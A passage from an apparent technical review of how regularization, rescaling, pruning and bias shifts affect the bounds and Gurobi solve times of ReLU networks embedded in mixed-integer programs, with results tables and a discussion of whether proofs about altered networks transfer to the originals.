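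| Clipped ReLU, M = 2 | 0.42 | +3 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 608 → 609 of 720 |
| Clipped ReLU, M = 5 | 0.56 | +1 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 608 → 606 of 720 |
| Dropout, 10% | 12.8 | −20 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 217 → 146 of 240 |
| Dropout, 20% | 15.4 | −21 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 217 → 152 of 240 |
| Linear programs for the bounds | 0.54 | +5.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 911 → 912 of 1,080 |
| Rescaling | 0.39 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 303 → 307 of 360 |
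| Rescaling and linear programs | 0.16 | +7.2 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 303 → 299 of 360 |

L1 regularization helped most. Among networks with 50 neurons per layer and more than four hidden layers, Gurobi solved none of the unregularized ones but almost all of those trained with moderate regularization. These counts are clearer evidence than the solve-time ratios, which include only problems that Gurobi solved both with and without the change and so leave out most of the unregularized networks.

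Strong regularization also makes the function simpler, which could shorten the search even if the bounds stayed the same. But the two weakest penalties cut solve time to between a fifth and a third of its original value while leaving the number of linear regions almost unchanged, so narrower bounds and additional stable neurons probably account for most of that gain. The share of stable neurons does not explain all of it. Solve time fell further with λ = 10⁻⁵ than with λ = 10⁻⁷ even though the share rose less, perhaps because the bounds were five times narrower.

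Accuracy limits how strong the penalty can be. The largest values of λ increased the error on test data, especially for Ackley's function. Weaker penalties left the predictions close to the true values, and moderate ones sometimes improved them.

Clipping kept the bounds roughly constant from layer to layer instead of letting them grow. But a clipped neuron can be inactive, active or capped, so its encoding needs two binary variables instead of one, which probably cancelled most of the benefit. Dropout made the bounds more than 12 times as wide and solve times about five times as long, which is a good reason to train without it if the network will be used in an integer program.

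### Rescaling without changing the function

The rescaling in the last two rows changes the weights but not the function. It uses the fact that max(0, ca) = c · max(0, a) for any positive c. For one neuron, the steps are:

1. Multiply its incoming weights and its bias by c. Its pre-activation, its output and both of its bounds are then multiplied by c.
2. Divide its outgoing weights by c. The next layer receives the same contributions as before.

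With c = 0.5, neuron 1 of the example has the pre-activation 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 and the bounds [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2]. Its outgoing weights become 2, so D's pre-activation is now 2h1 + h2 − 1, which equals D's original pre-activation for every input.

We can rescale every hidden neuron this way. This multiplies each weight between two hidden layers by the receiving neuron's factor and divides it by the sending neuron's. Plate and colleagues choose the factors that minimize the sum of all absolute weights and biases. Writing each factor as c = eᵗ makes this a convex problem in the variables t, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

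Minimizing the weights can widen some neurons' bounds. If we rescale only neuron 1 by a factor c, its incoming weights contribute 2c to the sum and its four outgoing weights contribute 4/c. The sum is smallest at c = √2, which widens the neuron's bounds to about ±2.8. Across the 360 networks with an ordinary ReLU, however, the average width of the bounds fell to 0.39 of its former value.

Solve time barely changed because rescaling produces an equivalent relaxation. Multiplying a, h, l and u by c changes the triangle's size but not its shape. Each solution of the old relaxation corresponds to a solution of the new one with the same inputs, z and network output. Rescaling therefore cannot make a neuron stable, remove a binary variable or improve the limit at any search node.

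Rescaling can change the solver's numerical behavior, because constraint tolerances are absolute. A violation of 10⁻⁶ in the rescaled output corresponds to 10⁻⁶/c in the original units, so the same violation matters more when c is small. Rescaling does not reduce the effect on the next layer of the leak from an almost-integer z, because the leak is c times as large but the outgoing weights are 1/c times as large. Differences in rounding and branching could explain the remaining 6% change in solve time.

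Plate and colleagues attribute part of the larger gain from combining rescaling with linear programs to additional stable neurons. But linear programs on a rescaled network give exactly the old bounds multiplied by c, so they prove the same neurons stable. The combination may look better because it was possible only for the 360 networks with an ordinary ReLU, while the results for linear programs alone also include 720 with a clipped ReLU, whose bounds the linear programs tightened less. Plate and colleagues also note that a few exceptional runs may have driven their average speedup.

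### Training for narrow bounds and a tight relaxation

In April 2026, Tsay tested penalties that directly target the integer program. One is the average width u − l over all hidden neurons, calculated with interval arithmetic. Another is the relaxation gap described earlier, calculated by solving a linear program at training inputs. The linear program's dual values show how the gap changes with each weight.

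This calculation treats l and u as constants, so it misses the effect of the weights on the bounds. Adding the width penalty approximately restores that effect.

Tsay used the same three functions as Plate and colleagues, with 25 neurons per layer, and minimized each network's output with Gurobi 13. The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers and λ = 10⁻⁴. The number of unstable neurons and the solve time, which was limited to 1,800 seconds, are for Ackley's function. Test error and training time are ratios to the values for unregularized training, averaged over the three functions.

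| Penalty | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Solve time (s) | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 123 | 1,304 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Stability, tanh version | 124.5 | over 1,800 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Distance to stability | 101 | 492 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Width | 99 | 470 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 592 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Width and relaxation gap | 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

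The combined penalty was far better than either part alone. The width penalty removed a fifth of the binary variables, and the gap penalty tightened the relaxation of the rest. Training took about 18 minutes instead of two, but a single solve here would make up for the extra time. On a network with 250 hidden neurons and a five-dimensional version of Ackley's function, the combined penalty cut the solve time from more than 1,800 seconds to 0.5.

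The penalty's strength still has to be chosen carefully. With λ = 10⁻³, the combined penalty raised the average test error of the five-layer networks to 3.75 times the baseline.

The comparison with L1 is not quite fair, because Tsay's L1 term sums all the weights while his width penalty averages over the neurons, so the same λ makes L1 much stronger. He did not test L1 with λ below 10⁻⁴, where Plate and colleagues found large speedups with little loss of accuracy. His results show that the new penalties work well, but not how they compare with a well-tuned L1 penalty.

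### Pruning large networks

In a March 2026 pruning study, Lastrucci and colleagues used much larger networks, with about 10,000 to 200,000 parameters. Two methods removed 25% of the remaining weights or neurons at a time, starting with the smallest, and retrained the network after each round. A third removed neurons after training with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's incoming weights toward zero together. They trained 780 networks on the Peaks function and 260 on a model of a chemical plant, and limited the solver to two hours per problem.

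In the deepest networks, the average interval width started near ten billion, and the third method reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude after removing 60% of the neurons. Removing individual weights narrowed the bounds more gradually. Once all of a neuron's incoming weights are removed, its output is constant and can be added to the next layer's biases, which eliminates the neuron.

Pruning made solving between ten and ten thousand times faster. The largest networks became solvable after the third method had removed 60% of the neurons, while ordinary neuron pruning had to remove 80% and weight pruning had to remove 99% of the weights. The pattern was similar with the open-source solver HiGHS.

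Removing 99% of the weights raised the average percentage error of the smallest deep networks by up to 70 points, which makes them useless. Larger networks lost much less accuracy, and mild weight pruning slightly improved some of the smallest. For the chemical plant, where the task was to maximize the hydrogen content of a gas, the problem took seconds or less to solve with sufficiently pruned networks, mostly with errors below 1%.

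The best penalty to combine with pruning is unclear. Lastrucci and colleagues found that penalizing squared weights (L2) worked at least as well as L1. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and weight pruning, the median error rose by 0.5 points with L2 and by 8.4 with L1. Tsay, who did not prune, dropped L2 from his larger tests because L1 had done better.

### Making nearly stable neurons stable

Plate and colleagues (2026), in their September paper on region-reduced networks, alter a trained network without retraining it from scratch. They run sample inputs through the network to find neurons that are almost always inactive or almost always active, and use valid pre-activation bounds to help select which ones to change. The method has three steps:

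1. Shift the biases of neurons that are almost always inactive so that they become stable, and remove them.
2. Merge neurons that tend to be active for the same inputs.
3. Shift the biases of neurons that are almost always active so that they need no binary variable.

A bias shift moves a neuron's l and u by the same amount, so it can put the interval on one side of zero but does not narrow it. If a neuron has the bounds [−5, 0.1], lowering its bias by 0.1 makes it inactive and changes its output by at most 0.1. In some cases the shift leaves the function unchanged. Linear programs gave neuron C the bounds [−2.5, 0.5], although its exact upper bound is −0.5. Lowering its bias by 0.5 reduces the upper bound from the linear program to 0, which is enough to prove the neuron inactive, and its output was already always 0.

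The team tested the method on a design problem that chooses among chemical processes, three of which are represented by networks. Computing time fell by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. The time reduction was smaller than in the other two studies, but the program also contained other process models and binary decisions that the method does not simplify.

### Is it still the same network?

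The objection that these methods make the question easier by changing it does not apply to rescaling or exact compression. Rescaling preserves the function for every input, and exact compression preserves it on the domain where the neurons are stable. Proofs about such a network also hold for the original, apart from rounding differences. Rescaling by powers of two can avoid these differences too, because it changes only the exponents of floating-point numbers, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format.

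Adding a penalty during training changes the network. If the regularized network is the one deployed, a proof about it applies directly to the system in use, though the network may be less accurate than one trained without the penalty. A training penalty doesn't help someone who must verify a network that another company has already trained.

The objection is strongest for pruning, merging and most bias shifts. If the user deploys the altered network, the proof applies to the network in use. Otherwise, the user needs a limit δ on how much any output can differ between the two networks over the input domain. If the correct label's score in the altered network exceeds every other score by more than 2δ throughout the domain, the correct label also has the highest score in the original. Test data cannot establish δ, and computing a valid one requires analyzing both networks together, which may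 be as hard as the original problem.

Counterexamples are easier to transfer, because the user can check one by running the original network on it. Lastrucci and colleagues describe earlier work by Pham and colleagues that solves the problem on a pruned network and applies the solutions to the full one. This can find good solutions or real counterexamples, but failing to find any proves nothing about the full network.

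When a network imitates a chemical process, staying close to the first trained version matters less than staying close to the process, because that version is itself only an approximation. Average test error is an incomplete check, since the solver searches for extreme outputs and may find them where the network is least accurate. The user should therefore also check the chosen operating point against the original process model.
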